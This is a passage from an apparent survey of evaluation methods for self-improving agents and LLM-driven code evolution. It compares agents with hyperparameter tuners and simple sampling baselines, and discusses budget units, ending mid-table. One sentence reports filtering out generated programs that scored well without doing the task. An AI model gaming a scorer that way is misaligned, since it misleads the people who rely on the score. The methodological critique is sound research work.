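In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly rewrites the program that trains a small language model. Each trial lasts five minutes, and the score measures how badly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better.

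Ferreira and colleagues extracted 14 settings from the original program and tuned them with several ordinary methods, including TPE, which learns from earlier trials which values tend to do well. But the agent could change anything in the training program. Every method had 24 hours of training time and three runs. The figures after ± are standard deviations across those runs.

| Method | What it could change | Best score (lower is better) |
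|---|---|---|
| Original program | Nothing | about 0.991 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any of the code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |

The Opus agent and TPE each improved on the original program by about 0.014, but TPE did so without editing any code. Comparing the agent only with the original program would make it look successful without showing that TPE did as well. Ferreira and colleagues say that the agent falls slightly short of TPE, but the difference of 0.0002 is far smaller than the variation between runs, so a tie is a better description.

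The choice of tuning method also matters. Random search achieved only about a quarter of TPE's improvement, so if it had been the only control, the agent would have seemed far better than tuning. The best method was Centaur, which combines an ordinary tuner with a language model that proposes about 30% of the trials. It did better than the Opus agent even though it could change only the 14 settings. So the language model was useful here even without the freedom to rewrite the code.

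This was a single task, and Opus 4.6 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a newer agent might beat TPE. The agent had an advantage because the 24 hours exclude the time the language model spent writing its proposals, but the tuners also had some expert help because people chose the ranges for the 14 settings.

*Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) reports a similar result on four tabular datasets. When each method had 50 trials, ordinary tuning matched or beat autoresearch on three of them. The best approach on all four was again a combination, in which an agent proposed alternative components and a tuner chose among them.

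Ordinary tuning did much worse in a broader set of tests. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. For six of these, they also ran a version where Claude Opus 4.6 could use tuning programs but could not change the published model's structure or training objective. Both versions had 12 hours on eight GPUs. The gains below are percentage improvements over the published model, and the last column is the tuning gain divided by the full agent's gain.

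| Benchmark | How the original researchers set the baseline | Full agent, mean of 4 runs | Tuning only | Share matched by tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART-Eval (genomics) | Fixed settings | 6.1% | 2.7% | 44% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | Fixed settings | 7.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| ATAT (astronomy) | Tuned | 0.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| CheMixHub (chemistry) | Systematic search | 11.6% | 1.4% | 12% |
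| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Systematic search | 45.9% | 4.3% | 9% |
| PFDelta (power grids) | Systematic search | 47.9% | 4.6% | 10% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that tuning alone cannot explain the agents' gains, and the evidence is strong for the last three benchmarks. On Mars-Bench, the agent replaced an old object detector with a better one, a change that adjusting the old detector's settings could not have made. On PFDelta, the largest gains came from a new training objective, which the agent found in only two of its four runs.

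The table also shows that the tuning control seems to matter most where the original researchers had used fixed settings. Further tuning matched nearly half of the agent's gain in those cases, compared with only about a tenth where the researchers had already run a systematic search. ATAT doesn't fit this pattern, but its gains are too small to be very informative. Six benchmarks with one tuning result each can't establish a rule, but we would expect this pattern if tuning mainly helps systems that nobody has tuned.

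Many self-improving agents start from deliberately simple systems, which are probably more like the untuned baselines than the tuned ones. Tuning the starting system could well produce a substantial part of their gains. It is less likely to produce all of them, because a tuner can only add a tool or a new kind of memory that someone has already built and made an option.

### Are default settings a fair baseline?

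Testing methods at their defaults can be reasonable, because most users never tune the software they install, and a method that works immediately is more useful to them than one that needs 50 trials. Defaults can also be more reliable on new problems. The tuned version of CMA-ES that beat LLaMEA's algorithm on problems with five variables did worse than the default version on problems with 10 and 20 variables.

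This supports comparing all the methods at their defaults, but not comparing one method's best settings with another's defaults, because the result then describes neither what an ordinary user would get nor what an expert could achieve.

Being easy to tune is also a merit, and it can count in a method's favor in a fair comparison. Lucic and colleagues acknowledge that a method with few settings has an advantage when every method gets the same number of trials. They consider this fair because people who use the methods face the same difficulty in tuning them. But a comparison can show this advantage only if every method gets a chance to be tuned.

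A defender of self-improving systems could go further and argue that automatic tuning is what the loop offers, since the user supplies a basic agent and gets back a better one. On that view, comparing the improved agent with the starting agent at its default settings is a fair way to show that the loop works at all. Showing that the loop is worth using also requires a comparison with an ordinary tuning program, which the user could have run instead with no more supervision and possibly at much lower cost.

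A comparison should also count the work of choosing the loop's own settings, such as the DGM's score threshold, as part of the effort the method requires, because a user with different tasks may have to repeat that work.

### Equal allowances and tuning curves

The simplest remedy is to decide in advance on the same tuning allowance for every method, such as a number of settings or an amount of computing time. The allowance should cover choices that researchers don't always think of as tuning, such as which language model or selection rule to use. For LLaMEA and EoH, this would have meant trying nine configurations of each, or choosing one configuration of each before the experiment.

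Giving every method the same number of trials can still favor some of them. Twenty trials may be plenty for a method with two settings but far too few for one with ten. The range of values matters too, because a tuner can waste most of its trials if the range is too wide and miss the best value if it is too narrow. Wen and colleagues avoided a fixed number of trials by tuning each optimizer until no single change helped. This gives every method a good chance to do its best but doesn't show how much tuning each one needed.

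A tuning curve shows both the score and the work. It plots the best score a method can be expected to reach against the number of settings tried. Suppose method A averages 52 with a standard deviation of 1 across its settings, and method B averages 50 with a standard deviation of 3. Under the same assumptions as in the first example, their curves cross:

| Settings tried | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
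| 1 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 10 | 53.5 | 54.6 |
| 50 | 54.2 | 56.7 |

A is the better choice for someone who can run only one or two trials, and B for someone who can run ten. A single reported score would hide this difference, and the developers of either method could present theirs as the winner by choosing a number of trials that favors it.

Researchers can draw such a curve from one batch of random trials. If they have N scores, sorted from the lowest, x₁, to the highest, x_N, the expected best of k randomly chosen trials is

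Σ xᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k),

where the sum runs over all N scores and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula works for random search, where the order of the trials doesn't matter. It doesn't work for TPE or a self-improvement loop, because each new trial depends on earlier ones. For those, researchers need several complete runs and can plot the best score so far after each trial.

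Lucic and colleagues examined how their GAN results changed with the number of settings tried. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018) made this test more realistic by assuming a user who first tries settings from published papers and then explores new ones. One optional addition to the training objective sometimes improved the images, but it added a setting to tune, which made it less efficient on a limited budget.

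Shared rules can enforce equal tuning across research groups. AlgoPerf, a competition for algorithms that train neural networks, has two sets of rules. In one, every entrant gets the same small number of tuning trials and must use one range of settings for all tasks. In the other, an algorithm has to do all its tuning during the timed run. The second set would suit self-improving systems well, because the time spent on every trial counts, whether a self-improving loop or an ordinary tuner runs it.

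Tuning the loop's settings with the same allowance would be expensive. SICA costs about $7,000 a run, so trying ten settings of its loop would cost about $70,000, and trying 50 would cost about $350,000. A cheaper option is to follow Wen and colleagues and tune on small versions of the problem first, then carry only the most sensitive settings over to the full one. Nobody knows yet whether the best settings for a short self-improvement run also suit a long one. The tuned-starting-system control avoids most of this difficulty because it adds only one more search with the same budget as the loop.

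## What happens when rival methods are rerun under the same conditions?

A new method's lead can shrink or disappear when researchers run it and its rivals under the same conditions. In a test across four kinds of task, two very simple baselines roughly matched much more elaborate search systems. Other studies have found tasks on which elaborate search helps, though the best-documented gain is modest.

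### Three ways to get a rival's score

Researchers can quote a rival method's score from its paper, rerun its developers' code, or reimplement the method from the published description.

Quoting a rival method's published score avoids rerunning it, and the score comes from people who knew how to run the method. But the score depends on their choice of model, tasks, budget and prompts. For example, *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* quotes a score of 78.3% for a 2026 system on the same 60 programming tasks where the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) scored 56.7%. The later system ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, while HGM used GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, so the scores don't show how much of the 21.6-point gap comes from the search method.

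When a rival has several published scores, as the DGM does, it also matters which one a paper quotes. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists DGM scores of 53.3% and 56.7% from other groups' comparisons. A new method's lead over the DGM would look 6.7 points larger against the original 50.0% than against 56.7%.

Some systems can't be rerun, so their published scores can only be quoted. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, has no public code. *TurboEvolve* (2026) therefore ranks only the systems it reran at matched cost, and lists AlphaEvolve's published score separately as a "reported reference".

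Rerunning the original code avoids most misunderstandings about how a method works, but old code may fail with new models, and such failures are poor evidence about the search method. Gideoni, Risi and Gal had this problem twice in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026). OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, often crashed with Gemini models, so they ran it with two GPT models instead, and it still failed on three of nine problems. ADAS, a system that designs agents, got worse when they replaced GPT-4o with the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, because many of the agents it designed failed while trying to draw plots or run code.

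Once a company withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it, and even an equally capable substitute may change the result. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, with the same starting solutions and budget. A model's score from solving a task directly only partly predicted how well the loop did with that model. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-7B had similar direct scores on a 60-city route-planning problem, but only Gemini kept finding better routes in the loop. The study covered one search method, so its results don't show whether a new model would also change the ranking of methods.

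Hardware affects a program's results whenever its score depends on speed or it has to finish within a time limit. Gideoni and colleagues ran one set of programming contests on their own machines instead of the cloud server that earlier researchers had used, and adjusted the time limits accordingly. Their scores can be compared with one another but not with those published earlier.

Researchers have to reimplement a rival method when it has no public code, and doing so can also help when they want every method to share the same tools and starting agent. But a missing prompt, a wrong setting or a bug can weaken the reimplemented method, and developers who expect their own method to win may not look very hard for such mistakes.

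### Reproducing a published result first

The best protection is to show that the rerun or reimplemented rival can still do what its developers reported:

1. Run the rival with its original model, prompts, tasks and budget.
2. Compare the result with the published score, allowing for normal variation between runs.
3. If they disagree, look for the cause, if possible with the help of the rival's developers.
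4. Once they agree, change one condition at a time until the rival runs under the same conditions as the new method.

Gideoni and colleagues did something close to this with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program-evolution system from Sakana AI. With its original prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result on a geometry problem in all three runs. Its lead developer, Robert Lange, helped with the runs, which makes it less likely that the team misused the system.

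If the original model is no longer available, step 1 is impossible, but researchers can still check their scoring code on the rival's published output. In the geometry problem, for example, a published list of circle positions and sizes should get the same score on any computer.

### How the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rivals were run

The comparison of HGM with the DGM and SICA is fairer than one based on quoted scores. Wang and colleagues adapted the DGM's public code and used it to run all three systems with the same models, the same starting agent and a limit of 800 attempts at single tasks.

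The experiment was close to a rerun of the DGM, using the starting agent from the original release with small changes such as a time limit and a cap on the length of its exchanges with the model. For SICA, it seems to have reimplemented only the search rule, which always modifies the best agent so far, gives it access to the full history, and tests each new agent on every task. The original SICA also had its own starting agent and a formula that rewarded low cost and speed. The experiment therefore mainly compares three rules for choosing which agents to modify and test, rather than three complete systems.

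On the 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SICA began to fail repeatedly after 360 attempts, enough to test six agents, because its prompts had become too long for the model. Its score of 50.0% therefore comes from less than half the budget. The cause may be that SICA keeps the full history, but Robeyns and colleagues had completed 15 rounds with the original, so the new set-up may have contributed. Wang and colleagues don't report reproducing the original run in the new code, which would have helped to settle this. On Polyglot, SICA finished its budget and still came last, but the gaps were small. The scores of SICA, the DGM and HGM match 15, 16 and 18 solved tasks out of 59.

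The limit of 800 attempts probably suited HGM. SICA tests each agent on 60 tasks, so it can test only about 13 agents. HGM tests agents one task at a time and creates a new agent whenever the number of agents is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of attempts so far. By the end it can have about 55 agents. Making good use of few attempts is a strength of HGM, but its lead might be smaller if the limit were higher.

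Wang and colleagues also compared HGM's best agent with SWE-agent, a harness designed by people, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. No checked result existed for SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini, so they took the settings of a leading entry that used Claude 4 Sonnet and switched the model to GPT-5 mini. HGM's agent scored 49.0% and SWE-agent 47.6%. On the 207 tasks that were not also in SWE-bench Verified, HGM's agent solved one more task than SWE-agent. This lead may not reflect a better design, because HGM had evolved its agent with GPT-5 mini, while SWE-agent's settings came from an entry for another model.

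A second comparison used the leaderboard score. HGM's agent scored 57.3% with GPT-5, and SWE-agent scored 56.7% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Because the models differ, this comparison is even weaker evidence about the two harnesses than the first.

HGM, the DGM and SICA all build new agents from earlier ones. Wang and colleagues did not test the simplest alternative, asking for many separate changes to the starting agent and keeping the best result. Gideoni and colleagues tested this kind of baseline on systems that evolve programs.

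### Two simple baselines

Code evolution is a search in which a language model writes programs, a scorer tests them, and the model sees some of the earlier programs when it writes new ones. Systems such as ShinkaEvolve add many refinements, including rules for choosing which programs to build on, separate populations that evolve in parallel, and a mix of cheap and expensive models. These systems do not rewrite their own search method, as a recursive system would.

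Gideoni and colleagues wanted to know how much these refinements help. They compared existing systems with two baselines:

- **Independent sampling** sends the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program.
- **Sequential conditioned sampling** first asks for a batch of programs. Each prompt for the next batch includes a few programs from the previous one, chosen at random from those that ran successfully. After several batches, it can start again from nothing.

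For the mathematical problems, a batch contained 20 programs, each later prompt included three earlier programs with their scores, and the search restarted after ten batches. Both baselines use scores to select programs only at the end, when they pick the best one. Sequential sampling has three settings of its own, independent sampling has none, and ShinkaEvolve has tens.

| Tasks | Rival | Limit | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
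|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | ShinkaEvolve | $20 per problem | Matched or beat it on 4 | Matched or beat it on 6 |
| Designing agents for AIME mathematics questions | ADAS and ShinkaEvolve | About 50 to 90 agent tests | About equal to ShinkaEvolve | Not tested |
| 10 programming contests from ALE-Bench | ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs per problem | Beat it on 8 | Beat it on 8 |
| 10 Kaggle machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 24 hours on one GPU | Matched or beat it on 2 | Matched or beat it on 6 |

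Gideoni and colleagues correctly conclude that at least one baseline matches or beats the specialized system in every domain. But choosing the better of two baselines gives the simple methods an extra chance to match the specialized system. Independent sampling, one of the two baselines, did clearly worse than AIDE.

### The mathematical problems

The nine problems came from the AlphaEvolve paper. In each, a program outputs a list of numbers, and a checker scores the mathematical bound that the list gives. In circle packing, for example, the program places 26 circles in a square without overlaps, and the score is the sum of their radii.

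| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve (quoted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
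| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Distances between 16 points | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

The three methods that Gideoni and colleagues ran tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four and lost on three, while independent sampling beat it on two and lost on five. So sequential sampling was about as good as ShinkaEvolve, and independent sampling was somewhat worse.

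Gideoni and colleagues favored ShinkaEvolve in the comparison by tuning it slightly, because it did poorly at its default settings. The most important change was to limit how long the model could reason before writing each program. They gave the baselines the same limit but did not tune them thoroughly. The choice of models was less even, because the baselines used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve mixed it with two cheaper Gemini models, as it is designed to do.

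The weakest part of the evidence is that ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. To estimate how often the baselines would match that run, Gideoni and colleagues reused the programs they had already generated. If c of n independent programs are at least as good as ShinkaEvolve's best, the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C counts combinations, as in the tuning-curve formula. With 10 good programs among 2,000 and a budget for 500, for example, the chance is about 94%. The calculation captures luck in the baseline's samples but treats ShinkaEvolve's score as fixed, although another run might have done better or worse.

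A single run can be misleading. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary strategies on five tasks. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one starting point was the best with forty.

The results also don't show that simple sampling can replace AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues could not run AlphaEvolve, which is closed and probably had a much higher budget, so they used ShinkaEvolve as an open substitute. Sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, but on the kissing number, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, it reached 438 against AlphaEvolve's 593. People had already reached 592 before AlphaEvolve, so the $20 searches fell far short of the state of the art.

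### Prompts as hidden advantages

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains a lot of expert advice. It gives the best known result, suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and recommends particular optimization tools. A rival method given only a plain description of the problem would have to discover all this itself.

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this expert prompt and three times with a minimal one, keeping the starting program and other settings the same. It reached its published result in all three runs with the expert prompt but only one with the minimal prompt. Six runs are too few to measure the prompt's effect. If the prompt made no difference, four successes in six runs would include all three expert-prompt runs one time in five.

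Giving every method the expert prompt would not have solved the problem. With that prompt, independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that someone wrote the prompt after watching ShinkaEvolve fail, so it corrects that method's typical errors. Such advice may be of little use to a method that usually fails in other ways.

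Expert knowledge can help the baselines too. In an earlier version of the study, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's published circle-packing result after 1,000 attempts when its prompt included an exact method for calculating the largest possible radii.

Gideoni and colleagues gave every method the same minimal prompt in their main comparisons. This shows which search does better without expert help, but a method that depends on good advice in the prompt may look worse than it would in practice. A second comparison could let each team write its own prompt using the same number of trials, so that prompt-writing counts as part of the tuning allowance.

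### Search spaces as hidden advantages

The search space is the set of solutions a method can produce. People usually define it before the search begins, and their choice can matter more than the search itself.

For the uncertainty inequality, for example, researchers had a bound of 0.3523, which AlphaEvolve lowered to 0.3521 by adjusting three numbers in a formula. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the formula so that it had more adjustable numbers and caused fewer rounding errors. For another $20 each, all three methods reached 0.3482, a far larger improvement than AlphaEvolve made with the original formula.

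With the search space restricted to circles of radius 0.1 or less, all three methods reached 2.514 on circle packing, well below the 2.636 that ShinkaEvolve reached without the restriction. Similar restrictions on two other problems made all the results worse and left the methods nearly tied.

These experiments support two conclusions. If one team uses a better formulation than another, its search algorithm may get credit for gains that came from the formulation. If every method reaches the best result that the formulation allows, the task can't show which algorithm is better.

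Self-improving agents also differ in their search spaces. An agent allowed to rewrite its tools, memory and time limits can reach designs that an agent allowed to change only its prompts cannot. If the first agent scores higher, its extra permissions may explain more of the gap than its rule for choosing which version to modify. Running both agents' rules with the same permissions would separate the two explanations.

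### Agents that lose to a majority vote

The agent-design experiment is the closest of the four to self-improvement, because the search produces a harness. Each method had to design an agent that answers AIME questions, using at most ten calls to the small model GPT-4.1 nano. The search selected harnesses by their scores on the 2024 questions, and the final test used the 2025 questions.

Gideoni and colleagues compared the results with a harness that needs no search. It runs the model on each question five or ten times and returns the most common answer. On the 2025 questions, this majority vote beat the harnesses from ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling.

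The searches failed mainly because their scores were too noisy. Each harness answered the 30 questions from 2024 three times, so luck had a large effect on which one came first. The chosen harnesses scored more than ten percentage points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 questions, while majority voting dropped only about five. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that can't explain why the chosen harnesses dropped so much more.

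When Gideoni and colleagues tested the same harnesses ten times instead of three, the scores on the 2024 questions fell, as one would expect if the harnesses had been chosen because of lucky scores. Independent sampling's apparent advantage over ShinkaEvolve also disappeared. A single test of ShinkaEvolve's harness had a 0.49 chance of scoring higher than a single test of the harness from independent sampling.

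A ten-answer majority vote fits within the limit of ten calls, so the searches could have produced it. Better testing brought independent sampling up to about the same level. Gideoni and colleagues retested the top 20% of the harnesses it produced with more repetitions, then chose the one most likely to beat the others in a single test. They estimate this costs half as much as testing every harness more thoroughly.

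They looked at the chance of winning because an average can hide how unreliable a harness is. Suppose one harness always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the rest of the time. The second has a higher average, 20.8%, but loses to the first nine times out of ten.

The three searches in this experiment did not run under fully matched conditions. ShinkaEvolve's first scores came from its own paper, where it used models from three companies to design the harnesses. Independent sampling used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ADAS used GPT-4o. The retests compare the finished harnesses fairly, but they can't show which search would do best with the same model. The loss to majority voting doesn't depend on how the searches compare, because all the harnesses used the same model to answer the questions.

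### Programming contests and Kaggle

The baselines had their clearest wins in the programming contests. Each method wrote 50 programs for each of ten optimization problems, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. The size of the lead surprised Gideoni and colleagues, who suggest that ShinkaEvolve may lose time by editing parts of programs instead of rewriting them, or may commit too early to a poor approach. Another possible reason is that the researchers turned off the non-Google models that ShinkaEvolve normally uses in these contests.

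In the Kaggle competitions, sequential sampling did better than AIDE on six of ten tasks. If the two methods were equally good, sequential sampling would win at least six about 38% of the time by chance, so the result is evidence that the methods are close, not that sequential sampling is better. Each method beat the median human entry in eight competitions and would have won five medals, two of them gold.

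Independent sampling did better than AIDE in only two competitions, even though Gideoni and colleagues gave both baselines an extra step for fixing programs that crashed. Access to earlier programs seems to help in this domain. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than its title might suggest, which is that reusing earlier work in a very simple way is often enough to keep up with a complicated search, though a search without any reuse sometimes falls behind.

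Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at larger budgets. They cite later work on mathematical proofs, where a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. But their own experiments cost tens of dollars and used models that are now well behind the best, so it is unclear whether the same systems would tie today.

### Where evolution does help

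In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models* (2026), Pirazzini and Lange found that ShinkaEvolve had an advantage. Least squares is the standard way to fit a straight-line relationship to data by minimizing the squared errors. Pirazzini and Lange asked language models for a faster program to do this at a required accuracy. Because a computer's speed varies from moment to moment, they timed each new program alongside the starting program and scored the ratio of the two times.

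One comparison gave ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling the same models, instructions, starting program and number of proposals (200 each). On one task, ShinkaEvolve's best program was 1.71 times as fast as the starting program, and the best independent sample was 1.48 times as fast. ShinkaEvolve's program was therefore about 1.16 times as fast as the best independent sample. On a second task, this ratio was 1.15.

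Lange helped develop ShinkaEvolve, so he has a stake in the result, but the baseline was strong. Matching the number of proposals may still favor evolution, because prompts that contain earlier programs use more tokens. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) and *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) therefore compare methods at equal token budgets.

The advantage may also be partly luck, since each method has one result per task. Pirazzini and Lange tried dividing the 200 proposals among several shorter evolutionary runs. On the second task, a single long run beat the best of two half-length runs by a factor of 1.23, so two evolutionary runs of 100 proposals did worse than 200 independent samples. On the first task, ten runs of 20 proposals did about as well as one run of 200. These results don't show a clear pattern of longer runs doing better.

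The researchers repeated ShinkaEvolve's search ten times on another task, but compared it with ordinary tuning instead of independent sampling. The tuner, TPE, chose among settings that the researchers had selected with expert knowledge. The evolved programs were 5% faster on average, but the standard errors are each roughly half the size of that gap, so the difference could be due to chance. Evolution's advantage was much clearer when TPE had an older, narrower list of settings, because TPE then found nothing faster than the best existing method.

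The results of independent sampling depended heavily on the prompt. In the version Pirazzini and Lange call "naive", the models received less information and a more basic starting program. None of the 200 samples improved on that program in either task. A study that used only this version as its baseline would have credited evolution with the entire gain.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) repeated each method more times. It used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write programs that divide a mobile network's radio capacity among different services, and compared prompting alone, evolution from scratch and evolution from five different starting programs. Each had ten runs of 64 proposals, with the same model, task prompt and scoring. Prompting alone gained little after the first few programs, while the evolutionary searches kept improving. These scores come from the 16 traffic recordings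 that guided the search, so they support the claim that evolution finds higher scores more strongly than the claim that its programs work better on new traffic.

One plausible explanation for the mixed results is that evolution helps when a good program needs several improvements that build on one another. A fast least-squares program is an example. In one case, the final program combined a new stopping rule, a different way of sampling the data, a smaller sample and more efficient code. Building on earlier programs helps less when a single attempt can already reach the best possible score, as in the uncertainty inequality, or when scores are too noisy to show which change helped, as in the agent-design experiment.

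The models may matter as well. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 models and found that the best results came from those that often made small improvements to the programs or solutions they were given. The models Pirazzini and Lange used, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are newer than those Gideoni and colleagues used and may be better at such refinement. Neither study ran its tasks with both generations of models, so they can't show whether the tasks or the models account for the different results.

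## What counts as an equal budget?

Two methods with equal budgets in one unit can have very different budgets in another. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve and their two simple baselines $20 each per mathematical problem, ShinkaEvolve took about ten hours and the baselines took one to three. Someone with a deadline could have run a baseline several times in the time one ShinkaEvolve search took.

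### The units in use

| Unit | What it leaves out | Methods it tends to favor |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | Length of prompts and reasoning, retries | Those that put a lot of computation into each proposal |
| Model calls | Length of each call | Those that send long prompts or ask for long reasoning |
| Tokens | Price differences, cost of running the tests | Those with short prompts, and those that use expensive models |
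| Dollars | Waiting time, hardware the researchers already own | Those that use cheap models |
| Processor hours | Work on a model provider's servers | Those that call a commercial model instead of running one locally |
| Wall-clock time | How many machines work at once | Those that make many attempts in parallel |

Proposals are easy to count and don't depend on prices, but counting them ignores how much reasoning goes into each one. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) instead held the number of tokens constant. On circle packing, writing fewer programs and reasoning more about each one gave higher scores. The result covers only one task, but it is more convincing than it would have been with equal numbers of proposals, because the extra reasoning used tokens that could have gone toward writing more programs.

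An unequal budget can make a result stronger if the method with the larger budget does worse. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 search harnesses on 12 combinations of model and problem. Within each combination, every harness generated the same number of programs. No harness was reliably best, and variants of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler harnesses. The full OpenEvolve puts extra earlier programs into its prompts, so it probably used more tokens than the simpler harnesses that outperformed it.

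An iteration count can also omit some of a system's work. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, gave most of the systems they compared 100 iterations each. Their own system, EvoX, also asks a model to write new search strategies when progress stalls, and its iteration count doesn't include those calls. They also report how much each system spent to pass a score of 0.031 on one geometry problem: less than $1 for EvoX and for a rival called GEPA, $7.60 for ShinkaEvolve and $15.40 for OpenEvolve. If these figures include the strategy calls, the extra calls don't explain EvoX's lead over ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on that problem. The result depends on the target score, though. GEPA stopped improving at 0.0323, so it would never have reached 0.033, while EvoX reached 0.0339.

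Dollars and hours can rank the same runs in opposite orders. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, built a self-improving coding agent called SIFT, in which a language model compares new versions of the agent before the slower tests finish. They report three runs:

| Coding model and judge | Steps | Model costs | Processor hours | Wall-clock hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
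| Qwen3-30B, judged by Qwen3-480B | 30 | $34.30 | 224 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, judged by GPT-5.4 | 30 | $33.70 | 188 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini, judged by GPT-5.4 | 20 | $86.80 | 59 | 2.1 |

The o3-mini run cost the most and used the fewest hours of both kinds. It had fewer steps, but the same pattern holds per step. It cost $4.34 and used about 3 processor hours per step, compared with roughly $1.10 and 6 to 7 processor hours for the Qwen runs.

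A time limit also tests whether an agent can manage its time. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, Lu and colleagues found agents rarely checked their remaining time. If time ran out partway through a test, the system discarded every answer finished so far, so a low score could come from poor time management.

The unit matters to the search itself too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, imagine a search with K directions to explore. Every step in any direction raises the score by the same amount, but one direction costs c per step and the others cost κc. A method that looks only at scores can't tell which direction is cheap. For a large budget, its expected gain in the worst case is at most about

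1/K + 1/κ

of the best possible gain. With ten directions and a cost ratio of ten, that is 20%. The same method would be as good as any other if every proposal cost the same. Their own system, CostAda, divides each gain by a measure of its cost. Its budget includes retries and requests for advice from the model but not the cost of running the evaluator, so it suits tasks that are cheap to test.

### What a proposal costs in tokens

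The most detailed measurements come from two papers by a team at IBM, *Evolution or Illusion?* (September 2026) and *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (October 2026). Both use the same design, testing three search strategies on five tasks with GPT-5 mini. Each strategy has 40 separate runs (seeds) of 200 iterations on each task, for a total of 600 logged runs.

The strategies are OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, which adjusts its search to recent progress. Two of the tasks are mathematical. One is circle packing, and the other is the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The other three tasks are about computer systems: assigning language models to processors (PRISM), planning cheap data transfers (Cloudcast) and scheduling database transactions.

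| Method | Tokens per proposal | Model calls per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 22,985 | 1.29 |
| EvoX | 26,992 | 1.82 |
| AdaEvolve | 33,907 | 1.52 |
| Independent sampling | 4,064 to 6,050, depending on the task | 1 |

The figures for the three strategies are averages over the five tasks. A single proposal uses between about 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the strategy and task. An evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs, which take up more space as the run goes on, while an independent sample needs only the task description.

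At about 23,000 tokens each, 1,000 OpenEvolve proposals use 23 million tokens. At 5,000 tokens each, the same number of tokens would buy

23,000,000 / 5,000 = 4,600 independent samples.

A study that allows each method 1,000 attempts gives independent sampling less than a quarter of OpenEvolve's tokens. Allowing each method the same number of model calls doesn't equalize tokens either, because one evolutionary call uses 3.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens as one sampling call.

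### How much the unit changes the result

Oved and colleagues then compared evolution with independent sampling at equal tokens, after removing programs that scored well without doing the task. The figures below are evolution's best score divided by sampling's, so 1.05 means evolution scored 5% higher. Each range covers the three strategies.

| Task | Equal proposals | Equal tokens |
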